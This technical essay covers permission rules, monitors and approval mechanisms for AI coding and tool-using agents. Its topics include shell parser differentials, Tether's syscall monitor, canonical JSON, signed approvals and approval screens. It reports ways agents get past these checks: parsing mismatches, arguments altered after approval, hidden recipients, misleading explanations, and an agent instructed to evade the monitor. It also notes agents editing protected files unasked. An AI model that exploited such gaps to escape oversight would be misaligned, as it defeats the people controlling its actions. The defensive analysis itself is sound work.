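Claude Code's Bash rules also match text, with `*` standing for any characters. A single space can change which programs a rule covers, so `ls *` matches only `ls`, while `ls*` also matches `lsof`. Before applying the rules, Claude Code splits a compound command at operators such as `&&` and `|`, and it runs the command without asking only if every part is allowed. It also removes certain wrappers, so a rule for a test command still applies if the agent adds a time limit. If it can't fully parse a command, it asks the user instead of treating the command as read-only.

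Allow rules are deliberately harder to match than deny rules. When a shell command begins by setting a variable, a deny rule skips the assignment and checks the command that follows, while an allow rule skips it only if the variable is on a list of safe ones. Claude Code's file rules treat symbolic links, which are files that point to other files, similarly. An allow rule applies only if both the link and its target match, while a deny rule applies if either does. This is also a good principle for any command with two plausible readings.

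Anthropic warns that a deny rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". An agent can start the same program in other ways. For limits that don't depend on the command's text, the company recommends a sandbox, in which the operating system restricts file and network access.

Codex, a coding agent from OpenAI, compares commands with its rules word by word. The rule `["gh", "pr", "view"]` matches commands whose first three words are exactly those. This prevents accidents like the one with `lsof`, but word order still matters. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, the rule doesn't match `gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888` because an option comes before `view`.

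Agents often pass a whole script to a shell, and then the list contains only `bash`, `-lc` and the script. Codex handles this case by parsing the script to a syntax tree. It splits the script only if it consists of plain words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`. For example, Codex judges this line as two commands:

```
git add notes.txt && refund-cli --order A17 --amount 10
```

A rule that allows `git add` doesn't allow the whole line, because the strictest decision about any part applies to all of it. If the amount were written as the variable `$amount`, Codex would not split the line. It would apply its rules to a single call to Bash, with the whole script as one argument. Codex does the same when a line contains redirections, wildcards, substitutions or loops.

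This fallback is strict only if no rule allows `bash -lc` in general, since such a rule would match every script. The fallback also weakens rules that forbid a program, because the program's name is inside a string that those rules don't examine. Such rules therefore need a cautious default for commands that no rule matches. Codex's rules decide which commands may run outside its operating-system sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Codex*, the sandbox typically limits the agent to the current workspace. An allow rule that is too broad therefore removes that limit from every command it matches.

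In the scripts that Codex splits, plain words contain nothing for the shell to expand, so the program receives the same words that appear in the tree, as long as the parser and the shell agree on this small grammar. But the tree doesn't establish which program `git` refers to. The `-l` option makes Bash run startup files, which can change the search path or define a function called `git`, so a defender has to protect those files and keep the search path fixed.

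The three products make different choices about the same problems:

| | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules compare | A list of words | Text, after some parsing | Text in JSON form |
| Compound commands | Split if made only of plain words | Split at shell operators | Split at `&&`, `\|\|` and `;` |
| Redirection to a file | Judges the script as a whole | Checks the file against its file rules | Asks, unless the rule permits redirection |
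| Conflicting rules | The strictest wins | Deny, then ask, then allow | The highest priority wins |

The difference in the last row affects how safely a team can add a rule. In Codex and Claude Code, a new allow rule can't override an existing prohibition, but in Gemini CLI it can if it has a higher priority.

Filters of this kind often fail. A survey by the security firm Adversa AI found that 10 of 11 open-source agents had filters that parsed some commands differently from Bash, according to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026). KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten* (2026) describes five security advisories from October 2026, for coding agents and an agent development kit, in which the approval step did not cover what actually ran.

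### What formal models of the shell can settle

Greenberg and Blatt built Smoosh, a formal model of the POSIX shell that also works as a real shell. It defines each small step the shell takes, starting from a command and the shell's current state, which includes variables, functions, aliases and the current folder. The command's text alone therefore doesn't determine the result.

Smoosh separates *expansion*, which produces the final words of a command, from *evaluation*, which runs it. Each can require the other. For example, the shell has to run `date` to expand `echo $(date)`, so a checker can't know the final words without running `date` or predicting its output. Smoosh's syntax tree has no construct for filename patterns, because the shell looks for them in the text that earlier expansions produce.

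Sometimes even the syntax tree depends on what an earlier command does:

```
if ./is-holiday; then alias each=for; else alias each=echo; fi
each order in A17 B52; do echo "$order"; done
```

The second line is a loop if `is-holiday` succeeds and aliases are on, but a syntax error if `is-holiday` fails. No algorithm can predict the result of every program, so none can always determine whether the second line is valid. *Parsing Posix [S]hell* points out that this makes static parsing of shell scripts undecidable. *Having Fun With 31.521 Shell Scripts* attributes the difficulty to the design of the language, in which the shell alternates between reading a piece of a script and running it.

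Ordinary scripts are easier to handle than this suggests. *Morbig* (Régis-Gianas, Jeannerod and Treinen, 2018) presents a parser that covers a realistic subset of the language without running the script. Debian's *morbig* explains that the parser applies `alias` commands only at the top level of a script, not inside a conditional like the one above. In an earlier paper, the same researchers used static parsing to analyse 31,521 scripts that Debian packages run when someone installs or removes them. A checker can be stricter and refuse any command that defines an alias. Bash also leaves aliases off by default when software starts it with `bash -c`.

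A checker has to model the particular shell that will run the command. The POSIX standard calls some shell behaviour "unspecified" in 70 places and "undefined" in 17, and shells handle these cases differently. Suppose a loop calls a function that runs `break` and then prints a word. Most shells ignore the `break` because the loop is outside the function, so they print the word. Greenberg and Blatt found that zsh and the old version of Bash supplied with macOS leave the loop without printing it. If the function issued a refund instead of printing a word, a checker that modelled the wrong shell would be wrong about whether the refund was issued.

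Shells also depart from the standard even where it is clear. Greenberg and Blatt ran 418 tests from the official POSIX suite and found no failures in Smoosh, 4 in Bash, and 20 to 35 in each of four other shells. Relying on a proof about POSIX behaviour therefore requires evidence that the installed shell behaves the same way on the commands the checker allows.

Smoosh can simulate a command without touching the real system. It follows a single path through the script, tracks file names but not file contents, and cannot run external programs. Given a copy of the shell's actual state, a similar tool could work out the final words of many commands in advance. A file created before the real command runs could still change what a pattern matches, and the tool would not know what the program does with its arguments. Lazarek, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back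 Again*, likewise attribute part of the complexity of shell programs to their use of opaque components. A checker that cannot tell what a program does can refuse unfamiliar programs, as LEANGUARD does, or run them to find out.

### Replacing the shell with typed tools

With a typed tool, the agent calls `copy_file(source, destination)` and the checker gets the two paths as separate fields. *Tether* shows why this helps, using Dogwood, an Amazon policy language that can refer to earlier tool calls. Suppose the shop wants to stop the agent from uploading a file that it has copied customer data into. With typed tools, a Dogwood rule can look for an earlier `copy_file` call whose source is the customer file and whose destination is the uploaded file. With a general shell tool, the history contains only command strings, so the rule has to match a particular string and misses other commands that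 make the same copy.

Strands Box, another Amazon product, reports file access for only some commands. Its own shell reports every file that its built-in commands read or write, so policies can refer to those files. Other programs run in a separate sandbox that doesn't report file access. The Tether researchers couldn't test this system on their benchmarks because it didn't support arbitrary Linux programs or general Python code, which coding agents use constantly.

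Typed tools offer little protection if the agent also has an unrestricted shell. Claude Code has a web tool that can be limited to certain domains, but Anthropic notes that an agent with shell access can still reach other addresses with ordinary network programs. A rule that forbids reading a file covers the built-in file tools and the shell commands that Claude Code recognises, but not a Python script that opens the file itself. Blocking both kinds of access requires a sandbox.

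The names of typed tools also need careful parsing. Gemini CLI joins an MCP server's name and a tool's name with an underscore, and its policy parser splits the combined string at the first underscore after the `mcp_` prefix. If the server's name contains an underscore, the parser identifies the wrong server, and Google warns that policies can then fail silently. Google advises users to avoid underscores in server names and to put the server's name in a separate field of the rule.

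### Tether's disposable file layer

Tether, which researchers from Google DeepMind, Google and two universities published in November 2026, runs each command before deciding whether to keep its effects. It handles a command as follows:

1. It places a disposable layer over the computer's files. The command can read the real files, but any changes go into the layer.
2. It runs the command and records its *system calls*, the requests that programs make to the operating system to open a file, start a process or use the network. A local proxy holds outgoing network requests.
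3. It converts the system calls and the proxy's records into a sequence of abstract actions, such as reading, copying or uploading a file.
4. A policy written in Lean judges the actions and updates a security label for each affected file.
5. If the policy allows every action, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise, it discards them.

Tether records 11 kinds of abstract action, depending on what a process has done so far. If the process writes to a file without having read any others, Tether records a write. If it has read one other file, Tether records a copy from that file, and if it has read several, a combination of them. If the process sends data over the network after reading files, Tether records an upload of each file it had read.

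A process may read one file and write unrelated data to another. System calls can't show whether the data are related, so Tether is deliberately cautious and assumes they are.

The labels let the policy take earlier commands into account. Suppose `customers.csv` is sensitive, `report.txt` is public, and the policy permits uploads only of public files:

| Command | Abstract action | Label of `report.txt` afterwards | Verdict |
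|---|---|---|---|
| Upload `report.txt` | Upload | Public | Allow |
| Copy `customers.csv` over `report.txt` | Copy | Sensitive | Allow |
| Upload `report.txt` | Upload | Sensitive | Deny |

The first and third commands have identical text, so a checker that judged each command by its text alone would have to treat them the same way. Writing σ(*f*) for the label of file *f*, the rule for a copy is:

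> σ(destination) becomes σ(source) ⊔ *ℓ*

Here *ℓ* is a label attached to the destination's folder, and ⊔ gives the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both of its inputs. The label follows the data through any number of copies, so one upload rule is enough. Tether also keeps a label for the agent, and this label becomes stricter when a command prints sensitive data for the agent to read.

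Tether must allow or block each network request before the command has finished. It holds the request, applies the policy to the actions so far, and then forwards or drops it. It can't recall a forwarded request. Suppose a script asks a payment service to refund an order, records the refund in a local file, and then attempts something forbidden. Tether discards the local record, but the refund has already gone through, and an agent that finds no record may issue it again. A payment service that recognises repeated requests would prevent the second refund.

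### How often Tether blocks harmless work

The researchers tested Tether on recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest for system administration and LinuxArena for software engineering. Some runs contained only a legitimate task, while others also contained an attack. They compared Tether with Claude Code's auto mode, in which a language model reviews the agent's actions. They tested auto mode both with its default rules and with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

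| Benchmark | Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 | 2.3% |
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Auto mode, default | 173 of 199 | 35.3% |
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Auto mode, with the policy | 164 of 199 | 14.7% |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 | 5.0% |
| LinuxArena | Auto mode, default | 142 of 145 | 5.7% |
| LinuxArena | Auto mode, with the policy | 143 of 145 | 1.7% |

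Tether blocked 74 harmless runs. In 50 of them, the agent had changed a protected file without being asked to, and in 7 it had contacted an undeclared site. The researchers reasonably consider these 57 denials correct under the policy. The other 17 involved reading sensitive files, often because a search command had opened every file in a folder. Tether can't determine from the system calls whether the agent used what the command read.

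The perfect detection rate applies only to runs that Tether can model. The researchers left out runs with background processes, database operations and other effects that Tether doesn't trace in detail. They also refined the policy by testing it on benchmark runs until it stopped blocking too many harmless ones, so the false-positive rates may be higher on new tasks. Even on these runs, auto mode with the policy blocked fewer harmless LinuxArena runs than Tether, but it missed two attacks.

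Several kinds of effect are beyond Tether's present tracing:

| Effect | Limitation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A process that outlives the command | Tracing stops when the command ends | A policy can block such processes |
| A database query | Tether detects the connection but doesn't interpret the query | A stricter policy can block the connection |
| Data moved through shared memory or `io_uring`, a fast Linux input and output interface | The usual read and write calls don't occur | Tether blocks both |
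| The contents of an encrypted web request | Tether decrypts requests only to the simulated sites in its tests | Developers could add a proxy that decrypts traffic |
| Harmful code in a file the agent may edit | The system calls look like any permitted edit | Something else has to judge the content |

The researchers count 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs as requiring a judgement about content, which no formal monitor of this kind can make. A stricter policy that blocks background processes and databases could intercept another 36.3% and 71.5% of runs, respectively. Blocking is safe, but a team whose agent needs a database would have to approve those commands by hand or do without much of the agent's help.

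### Does observation remove the differential?

Bash parses a command once, and Tether keeps or discards the file changes from that same run, so Tether doesn't have to predict how Bash will parse it. By the time Tether decides, Bash has already expanded every alias, variable and file pattern. If a wrapper damaged the command on its way to the shell, Tether applies its policy to the damaged version that ran.

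But converting system calls to abstract actions is still a second reading. *Tether* calls this conversion the "semantic contract" on which its guarantees depend. The Lean proofs begin with abstract actions, so they remain true even if the conversion leaves out an upload. The conversion is part of the trusted base, along with the operating system's kernel, the tracer, the disposable file layer, the network proxy, and Lean's proof checker, compiler, and runtime.

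If *t* is the sequence of system calls and *m*(*t*) the sequence of abstract actions, the agreement condition becomes roughly:

> Every effect in *t* that the policy restricts appears in *m*(*t*).

This requirement is easier to satisfy than exact agreement, because an extra read or upload usually causes only an unnecessary denial. But mistakenly recording a deletion or copy could make Tether treat a sensitive file as public, because a deletion resets the file's label to the least restrictive one and a copy replaces the destination's old label. The conversion can therefore include extra actions that make labels stricter, but it has to be exact about actions that relax them.

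The conversion is also easier to test than a filter for shell commands, because all ordinary programs use the same operating-system interface and a tester can compare the result with a known answer. The researchers generated sequences of file operations, carried each one out with randomly chosen commands and system calls, and checked that Tether reached the expected verdict and labels. They also told an attacking agent to get past the monitor on ten tasks. Its success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions as they repaired the gaps it exposed, including the handling of hard links, which give one file several names. This is encouraging, but ten tasks and one attacking model are too few to establish that no gaps remain.

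So Tether moves the differential from the shell's grammar to a narrower interface, but its abstract actions omit details that some policies need. An upload action names a file and a destination, and a send action names only a destination. Neither has a field for an amount, so a Tether policy can control whether the agent contacts the payment service but can't enforce the $100 refund limit. To enforce the limit, the shop needs a typed refund tool or a check in the payment service.

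## Giving the checker and the executor one reading

A typed refund tool gives the policy checker an amount to compare with the $100 limit, but the payment code may still get a different amount from the same text. One way to meet the agreement condition is to make two parsers behave alike on every input. It is usually easier to let only one component interpret the model's text. The main designs, from strongest to weakest, are:

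| Design | What the executor receives | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| One parse in one process | The object that the checker approved | Nothing changes the object after the check |
| Canonical form between processes | New text, written from the approved call | The executor reads this text as the same call |
| Two parsers compared, then the original text forwarded | The model's text | Whenever the two parsers agree, the executor agrees with them |
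| Strict validation, then the original text forwarded | The model's text | The executor reads every valid text as the checker does |

### One parse in one process

When the scaffold, the checker and the tool all run in one program, the scaffold can parse the call once and pass the result to both:

```
call = parse(text)
if check(call):
    execute(call)
```

The unsafe version differs only in its last call, `execute(text)`, which makes the executor parse the text again. In the safe version, the executor doesn't parse the text, so the agreement condition holds however `parse` treats repeated names or large numbers.

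The object must not change after the check. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) examined how ten agent frameworks handle approvals. In one of them, CrewAI, code that runs after an approval can alter the approved arguments. Making the object read-only prevents this.

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested a fuller version of this design, which they call a shared parse. It also parses any argument that the operator has marked as containing JSON text, removes every field outside the approved schema and fills in defaults, all before the check. They tried it and several alternatives on 7,412 inputs crafted to make a checker and an executor disagree. With a checker that keeps the first copy of a repeated name and an executor that uses Python's parser, the results were:

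| Defence | Inputs that ran an unapproved action |
|---|---|
| None | 361 |
| Strict schema validation | 352 |
| Check the parsed call, forward the original text | 361 |
| Shared parse | 0 |

The two middle defences achieved almost nothing because the executor still parsed the original text. The shared parse also let nothing through with five other pairs of checker and executor, and it blocked none of 1,120 ordinary calls. Each part of the design was necessary. When the researchers stopped removing undeclared fields, 48 inputs got through on one executor. When they stopped parsing JSON text inside arguments, up to 148 got through.

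Parsing each tool call with two parsers and rejecting it if the results differed worked only when one parser shared the executor's quirk. Comparing two settings of Python's parser caught ordinary repeated names but missed an oddity in how one executor matched names. A team can't rely on this method unless one of its parsers behaves exactly like the executor's, and the next release may break that match.

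### The round-trip condition

A gateway and an executor in separate processes can't share an object, so the gateway has to send the call as bytes. It should discard the text it received and write new text from the call that the checker approved.

Let *w*(*a*) be the bytes that the gateway writes for a call *a*. As before, *e* is the executor's reading, including any conversion it makes, and ⊥ means that it rejects the input. The *round-trip condition* is:

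> For every call *a* that the checker allows, either *e*(*w*(*a*)) = *a* or *e*(*w*(*a*)) = ⊥.

Suppose the executor runs a call. The checker allowed some call *a*, so *a* is in the set *P* of permitted calls. The gateway sent *w*(*a*), and the executor didn't reject it, so *e*(*w*(*a*)) = *a*. The executed call is therefore in *P*, despite the second parse.

This argument doesn't involve the model's original text. The agreement condition covers every string that the checker allows, including strings with repeated names, strange escapes and numbers in unusual notation, while the round-trip condition covers only one string for each approved call, in a format that the gateway's developers choose. An executor that keeps the last copy of a repeated name can violate the agreement condition and still satisfy the round-trip condition, because the gateway never writes a name twice.

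The condition also rules out the mismatches over units and defaults described earlier, because in both cases *e*(*w*(*a*)) is a different call from *a*.

Strictly, *w* doesn't have to produce a canonical form. Any writer will do if the executor reads its output correctly. A canonical form has the further advantage that two programs can write the same call independently and get identical bytes, which allows the executor to check itself:

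1. It receives bytes *c* and parses them into a call, *e*(*c*).
2. It writes that call in canonical form, which gives *w*(*e*(*c*)).
3. It runs the call only if the result is identical to *c*.

If *c* is *w*(*a*) and the check passes, then *w*(*e*(*c*)) = *w*(*a*). As long as *w* never writes two different calls the same way, *e*(*c*) must be *a*. The executor then needs a correct writer but not a correct parser, because it refuses any call it misreads. This works only if the tool uses the same values that the executor wrote out in step 2.

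Without such a check, a team can test the round-trip condition on many calls or, for some formats, have a computer check a proof that the condition holds.

### The refund call in canonical JSON

The RFC Editor's *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, also known as RFC 8785, describes one canonical form for JSON. The RFC Editor published it for information rather than as an internet standard, so software that accepts JSON doesn't have to support it. Docs.rs' *reliakit-json 0.2.2*, the documentation of a Rust library that implements the scheme, summarises its rules:

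- Sort the names in each object by the numerical codes of their characters.
- Remove spaces and line breaks outside strings.
- Escape only the characters that JSON requires.
- Write each number in the shortest form that gives back the same double, the 64-bit format that JavaScript uses.

Here are two ways to write the refund of $10 on order A17:

```
{"name": "refund", "arguments": {"order_id": "A17", "amount": 10}}
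{"arguments": {"amount": 1.0e1, "order_id": "\u004117"}, "name": "refund"}
```

The second uses an exponent for the amount and an escape for the letter A. Both have the same canonical form:

```
{"arguments":{"amount":10,"order_id":"A17"},"name":"refund"}
```

The name `arguments` comes before `name`, and `amount` comes before `order_id`. In hexadecimal, the gateway sends these 60 bytes:

```
7b 22 61 72 67 75 6d 65 6e 74 73 22 3a                  {"arguments":
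7b 22 61 6d 6f 75 6e 74 22 3a 31 30 2c                  {"amount":10,
22 6f 72 64 65 72 5f 69 64 22 3a 22 41 31 37 22 7d 2c   "order_id":"A17"},
22 6e 61 6d 65 22 3a 22 72 65 66 75 6e 64 22 7d         "name":"refund"}
```

The standard parsers in Python, JavaScript and Go all read this text as a refund of 10 on order A17, so the condition holds for this call.

The version with two amounts, 10 and then 1,000, has no canonical form because the scheme forbids repeated names, so a gateway that follows the scheme rejects it. If the gateway's JSON parser instead silently drops the second amount before the rest of the gateway can detect the repetition, the checker checks 10, the gateway writes 10, and the shop pays $10 because the executor never receives the 1,000.

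Numbers are the scheme's main weakness. A gateway that stores numbers as doubles rounds very large order numbers, so two neighbouring orders can have the same canonical form. An approval for one then covers the other. The RFC Editor recommends writing such numbers as strings. The tool's schema should require this, because the gateway may already have rounded the number by the time it writes the canonical form.

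Software described as following the scheme can also format numbers incorrectly. Python's JSON library writes 10.0 as `10.0`, whereas the scheme requires `10`. Kodathala and colleagues tested a Microsoft approval toolkit that writes decimals as Python does, a difference noted in its documentation. For three of five sample numbers, a program that followed the scheme would compute a different hash and refuse a valid approval, which is safe but confusing.

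### What a hash or signature protects

A hash is a short fingerprint of some bytes, and a signature proves that the holder of a secret key endorsed them. Either can show that the bytes didn't change on the way to the executor, but neither prevents a parser differential, in which two components read the same bytes differently. If the checker reads $10 from a call with two amounts and approves it, an executor that reads $1,000 will still pay $1,000 after confirming the gateway's hash.

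What matters is which version the gateway forwards:

| Gateway signs | Gateway forwards | Executor pays |
|---|---|---|
| The text it received | The text it received | $1,000 |
| The canonical form of the approved call | The text it received | $1,000 |
| The canonical form of the approved call | The canonical form | $10 |

The second row assumes that the executor verifies the signature and then parses the original text without comparing the result with the signed version. If the executor also converts its result to canonical form and makes that comparison, it detects the difference and rejects the call.

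A signature becomes useful once the executor runs the canonical form, because it stops anyone between the gateway and the executor from changing the call. In the tests by Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, the gateway computes a seal from the canonical call, the call's identifier and a key shared with the executor. The executor verifies the seal before parsing anything. Without the seal, someone on the path could insert a repeated name after the check on five of six executors.

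The identifier in the seal also prevents mix-ups between calls in the same reply. When a reply contained a permitted read and a forbidden deletion with missing or confused identifiers, the deletion ran in 10 of 18 trials without the design and in none with it. But the seal doesn't stop someone who has the key, and a second copy of a sealed call can still run unless the executor records which calls it has already run.

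The log should also record the canonical call that the executor received. A log that contains only the checker's reading will show a $10 refund even if the shop paid $1,000.

### When normalising changes the call

Some systems simplify a call before hashing it, so that trivial differences don't require a new decision. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a layer between an agent and its tools that reduces each action to a canonical form and then issues a signed permit for the hash of that form. The executor does not act without a permit. In a benchmark, all 10,000 direct calls without a permit failed.

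Faramesh's canonical form discards more than the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (RFC 8785) does. In one of the paper's examples, three email calls get the same hash. The second lists its fields in a different order from the first, which doesn't change the data. The third adds a trailing space to the message and a field with a null value. RFC 8785 would keep the third call distinct, because it treats spaces inside strings and null fields as data.

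An extra space rarely matters in an email, but it can matter in a password or a Python program, and earlier examples showed that a null field can change an amount. If the executor accepts a permit for the hash and then runs the caller's original version, it may run something that was never checked against the policy. If it runs the canonical form instead, the worst outcome is that the action lacks a space or a field that the model included. So the more a system simplifies calls before checking them, the more important it is to execute the canonical form.

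Faramesh also uses the hash to prevent duplicates. Fatmi sent one million copies of a call through 64 workers, and none ran twice. This protects against accidental retries, but two legitimate refund calls would also be identical if a customer returned two ten-dollar items from the same order. A separate identifier for each intended action lets the system tell a retry from a new request.

### References to stored values

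A model often has to copy a value from one place to another, such as an order number from a search result into a refund call. Each copy is another chance for an escape or quotation mark to go wrong. *Agenra* avoids most of this copying. When a tool returns a result, the system stores it permanently and gives the agent a *handle*, a name for the stored value. The agent then writes a call such as:

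```
refund(order_id=v1, amount=v2)
```

Agenra looks up `v1` and `v2`, checks the values it finds and passes them to the tool. The agent can't submit one value for checking and another for execution, because it never supplies the values itself.

Handles also record where a value came from. In the paper's main example, an agent is allowed to email the public part of a private report. A rule requires the message body to come from the tool that removes private fields. Text from another source doesn't qualify, even if it is identical, because it has a different handle.

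A reviewer can approve a single call for one use. The approval lists the operation, the handle for each argument and the values. Agenra uses up the approval before the tool starts, so retrying a failed call requires a new one. The deployed version, written in Lean, compares the approved and proposed calls field by field. A Python reference version, which the researchers use for conformance tests, compares hashes, so its correctness also depends on the assumption that two different calls never have the same hash. This is a safe assumption for modern hash functions, but comparing the fields directly removes it from the trusted base.

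The proofs don't cover the Python layer around the Lean core. This layer translates the policy, connects handles to stored values, sends data to Lean as JSON and calls the tool. If it translated a handle wrongly, or called the tool with different arguments from those that Lean checked, the theorems would still be true. The layer is small and the agent can't write to it directly, so it is easier to review than a parser for arbitrary model output, but it contains a hop that needs the round-trip condition. The Lean version took 1.7 to 2 times as long as the Python version, which amounted to at most about 3 milliseconds for a task of three to five calls.

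Handles work well for data that moves between tools. In Agenra's exact-call approvals, each argument has to be a stored value or a literal the application fixed in advance. A note the model writes for the customer would first have to become a stored value, and the model's text would need parsing at that point.

### What an approval covers

Many agents pause for approval before a risky call, and the call then waits in memory or a database until someone responds. If the approval names only the session or the tool, the call can change in the meantime. Kodathala and colleagues were able to test this in eight approval mechanisms in agent frameworks. Three prevented changes after approval, one did so partly, and four did not. LangGraph and Agno, for example, run the call with whatever arguments are in the saved state when the agent resumes.

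Three systems tie an approval to something more specific. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) presents a prototype called CIM, Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway called ASU, and *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents EffectMatch.

| System | What the approval names | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Faramesh | The normalised action, the policy version and the system's state | Details that normalising removes, if the original runs |
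| CIM | The exact command that reaches the mediator | Anything the command does that the analyser can't recognise |
| ASU | The tool, its arguments and the resolved targets, for one use | Side effects inside the tool |
| Agenra | The operation, stored values and their contents, for one use | A tool that does more than it declares |
| EffectMatch | The lasting changes, the task's state and one execution | Changes outside the observed area, or too fine for the comparison |

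ASU shows how to keep a call from changing between approval and execution. The gateway converts the call into a description with full paths and a list of every recipient, stores it and hashes its RFC 8785 form. The user's phone signs a message that contains this hash. To proceed, the agent sends the gateway only an approval number, and the gateway runs the call from the stored description. If the agent sends arguments again and their hash differs, the gateway runs nothing. In scripted tests, changing the arguments after approval always succeeded when the approval covered only the session, and never with ASU.

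CIM uses the same kind of check for shell commands, and it rejected all three substitutions Weng tried. But the prototype doesn't intercept commands itself. Weng assumes the agent has no other way to act and can't tamper with the approval screen, and both assumptions are hard to satisfy on a developer's laptop.

Even a perfect record of the call may not determine its effect. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* describes "stale consent", in which an approved call has a different effect because an alias, a default or the system's state has changed. Suppose the refund tool accepts "latest" as an order number. It means A17 when the customer approves the refund, but B52 if the customer places another order before the refund runs. Resolving "latest" to A17 before the check fixes this case. *Agent Approval Laundering* (2026) points out that a record can also identify the approved call correctly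 but omit effects that follow from it.

EffectMatch compares the changes a command makes with the changes the application approved. Suppose an application approves changing an invoice from "pending" to "paid", but a database trigger also creates a notification. EffectMatch runs the command in an uncommitted transaction, lists the changes, finds the extra notification and cancels the transaction. On 206 public business tasks, it allowed every correct execution and stopped every incorrect one that the researchers introduced.

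This could catch a parser differential at the last moment. If the checker approved a $10 refund and the executor recorded $1,000, the recorded change wouldn't match the approved one. But the comparison has to include values. Some of EffectMatch's settings compare only the type of operation, the table and the number of writes, so they can't distinguish a $1,000 refund from a $10 one when each writes one row. The comparison also comes too late if the tool has already sent money through an outside payment service, because EffectMatch can then only report the mismatch and stop later steps. It is therefore a valuable second defence for databases, but for payments the shop still needs to control what the executor receives.

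### What an approver should see

A person who approves a call is also a policy checker, and the screen determines their reading. If the agent writes the description, the person approves the agent's account of the call. Raw JSON is not much better, because a repeated name or an escaped letter is easy to miss. The screen should therefore display the canonical call that will run, and trusted code should produce it:

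```
REFUND $10 for order "A17"

order_id   "A17"   text
amount     10      whole dollars

Refunds today after this one: $1,950 of $2,000
```

ASU puts quotation marks around text so that readers don't mistake the word "true" for the value `true`. It makes invisible characters visible, lists every recipient, account, address and file path, and shortens long values only with a warning and a way to expand them. Names the agent chose appear in a separate area so that they can't be confused with the system's own labels. Any explanation from the agent stays collapsed and is labeled as possibly false.

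To test these cards, Kodathala and colleagues asked 15 language models to act as approvers. In one example, the user wanted to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a hidden recipient. All 15 models approved the email when shown only the agent's description and refused it when shown the card. Across all the attacks, the models refused 30% when shown the description and 98% when shown the card.

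The models also refused 16% of harmless requests on the card. Most of these refusals happened because the test used placeholder text where a real email would contain a report. Without them, the rate would have been about 2%. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show how often people would notice the same differences.

Attacks on a simulated approver who believed whatever the agent wrote succeeded 54% of the time, with or without the card. When the researchers removed the agent's explanation, the rate fell to 5%. The language models did about equally well with and without the explanation. Some people will trust a fluent explanation, so leaving it out is the safer default.

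The last line of the refund card reflects another problem, which is that an action may be acceptable by itself and still complete something the user forbade. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends a display that restates what the user wanted, names the exact action, explains its combined effect with earlier ones, and makes each statement easy to verify. Reviewers approved fewer unsafe actions with this display than with a log that contained the same evidence, although the sample was too small to determine how large the difference was.

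### What it costs

A canonical form requires a fixed list of fields, which can become outdated when a tool changes. Suppose the refund tool's developers add a required field called `reason`. The gateway removes it because it isn't in the approved schema, and the tool rejects every refund until someone updates the schema. If the new field is optional, refunds continue without the reason, which is less disruptive but may go unnoticed for months.

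Closed schemas cause these failures, but they also stop a tool's owner from adding a field that the policy doesn't cover. Few tool developers have adopted them so far. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz collected the schemas of 5,778 tools from 106 servers and found that all of them accept undeclared fields. A team that wants closed schemas has to write and maintain its own versions. *AID-Guard* (2026), a system that authorises each effect of an agent, explicitly assigns this job to whoever maintains the deployment. Comparing the approved schema with the tool's current one at start-up would at least replace an unexplained failure with a clear message.

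How often calls are refused depends heavily on what the agent does. The shared parse blocked no ordinary calls in its tests because the tools had typed arguments. Shell commands are much harder to check. Weng's prototype couldn't classify 87.0% of 28,798 everyday commands, mainly because they used programs outside its list of trusted ones, and it would ask the user about each of them. It also passed, without warning, 10.0% of 1,330 known ways to misuse ordinary programs, all of which used trusted programs. Shortening the list would let less misuse through but leave more everyday commands unclassified. Few people would read so many requests carefully, so binding approvals to shell commands makes sense mainly for agents that run a small set of programs.

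Arguments that contain another language are harder to handle. Canonical JSON guarantees that a string reaches the tool unchanged, but not what the tool will do with it. If the string is a database query, a shell command or more JSON, another parser will read it. A gateway can treat inner JSON like the rest of the call if it knows which strings contain it. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz found 24 tools whose descriptions mention such a string, but none whose schema marks it, so the operator has to find these arguments by hand.

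For other languages, the best solution is to replace the string with typed fields, such as an order number in place of a whole query. ASU represents a command as a list of separate arguments, which a program can receive without a shell. Where a shell has to read the text, a system can send it through a channel that earlier hops don't parse, as INTACT does. This preserves the text, but the shell's interpretation of it still has to be checked. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a gate that requires separate permission for any content that the receiving tool will interpret. This at least prevents an approval to "call the database" from covering every possible query.

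### Is one parser a single point of failure?

Engineers often use two independent components so that one can catch the other's mistakes. A shared parser can give up some of that protection, depending on the kind of mistake.

A parsing mistake is safer for policy enforcement when the checker and the executor share it. If a shared parser misreads $1,000 as $10, the customer gets the wrong refund, but the payment is within the refund limit. If only the checker's parser had that bug, the checker would approve the refund and the executor would pay the full $1,000, which is over the limit.

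A mistake in the shared parser can still cause damage that the policy permits. If the parser reads order A17 as A71, and the customer owns both, the shop refunds the wrong order and nothing reveals the error. Worse, a memory fault in the parser could let an attacker take over the process that contains both the checker and the executor. A small format and a memory-safe language make this less likely, and running the parser in a separate process limits the damage. A crash is less serious, because no calls run until the parser restarts, but it matters where stopping is dangerous.

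A team can add a second parser before the check and reject the input if the two parsers disagree. Comparing parsers failed in the earlier tests because the executor then used the original text. If the gateway instead forwards only the canonical form, the second parser can prevent mistakes but can't introduce a new difference between the checked call and the executed one. The only drawback is that some calls fail when the parsers disagree.

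The gateway's writer also becomes part of the trusted base, since a bug there could turn an approved 10 into 100. It is much simpler than a parser because its input is always a valid call, so it never has to interpret malformed text. Its bugs would also tend to appear in ordinary use, and a team can catch them by parsing each canonical call and comparing the result with the original before sending it.

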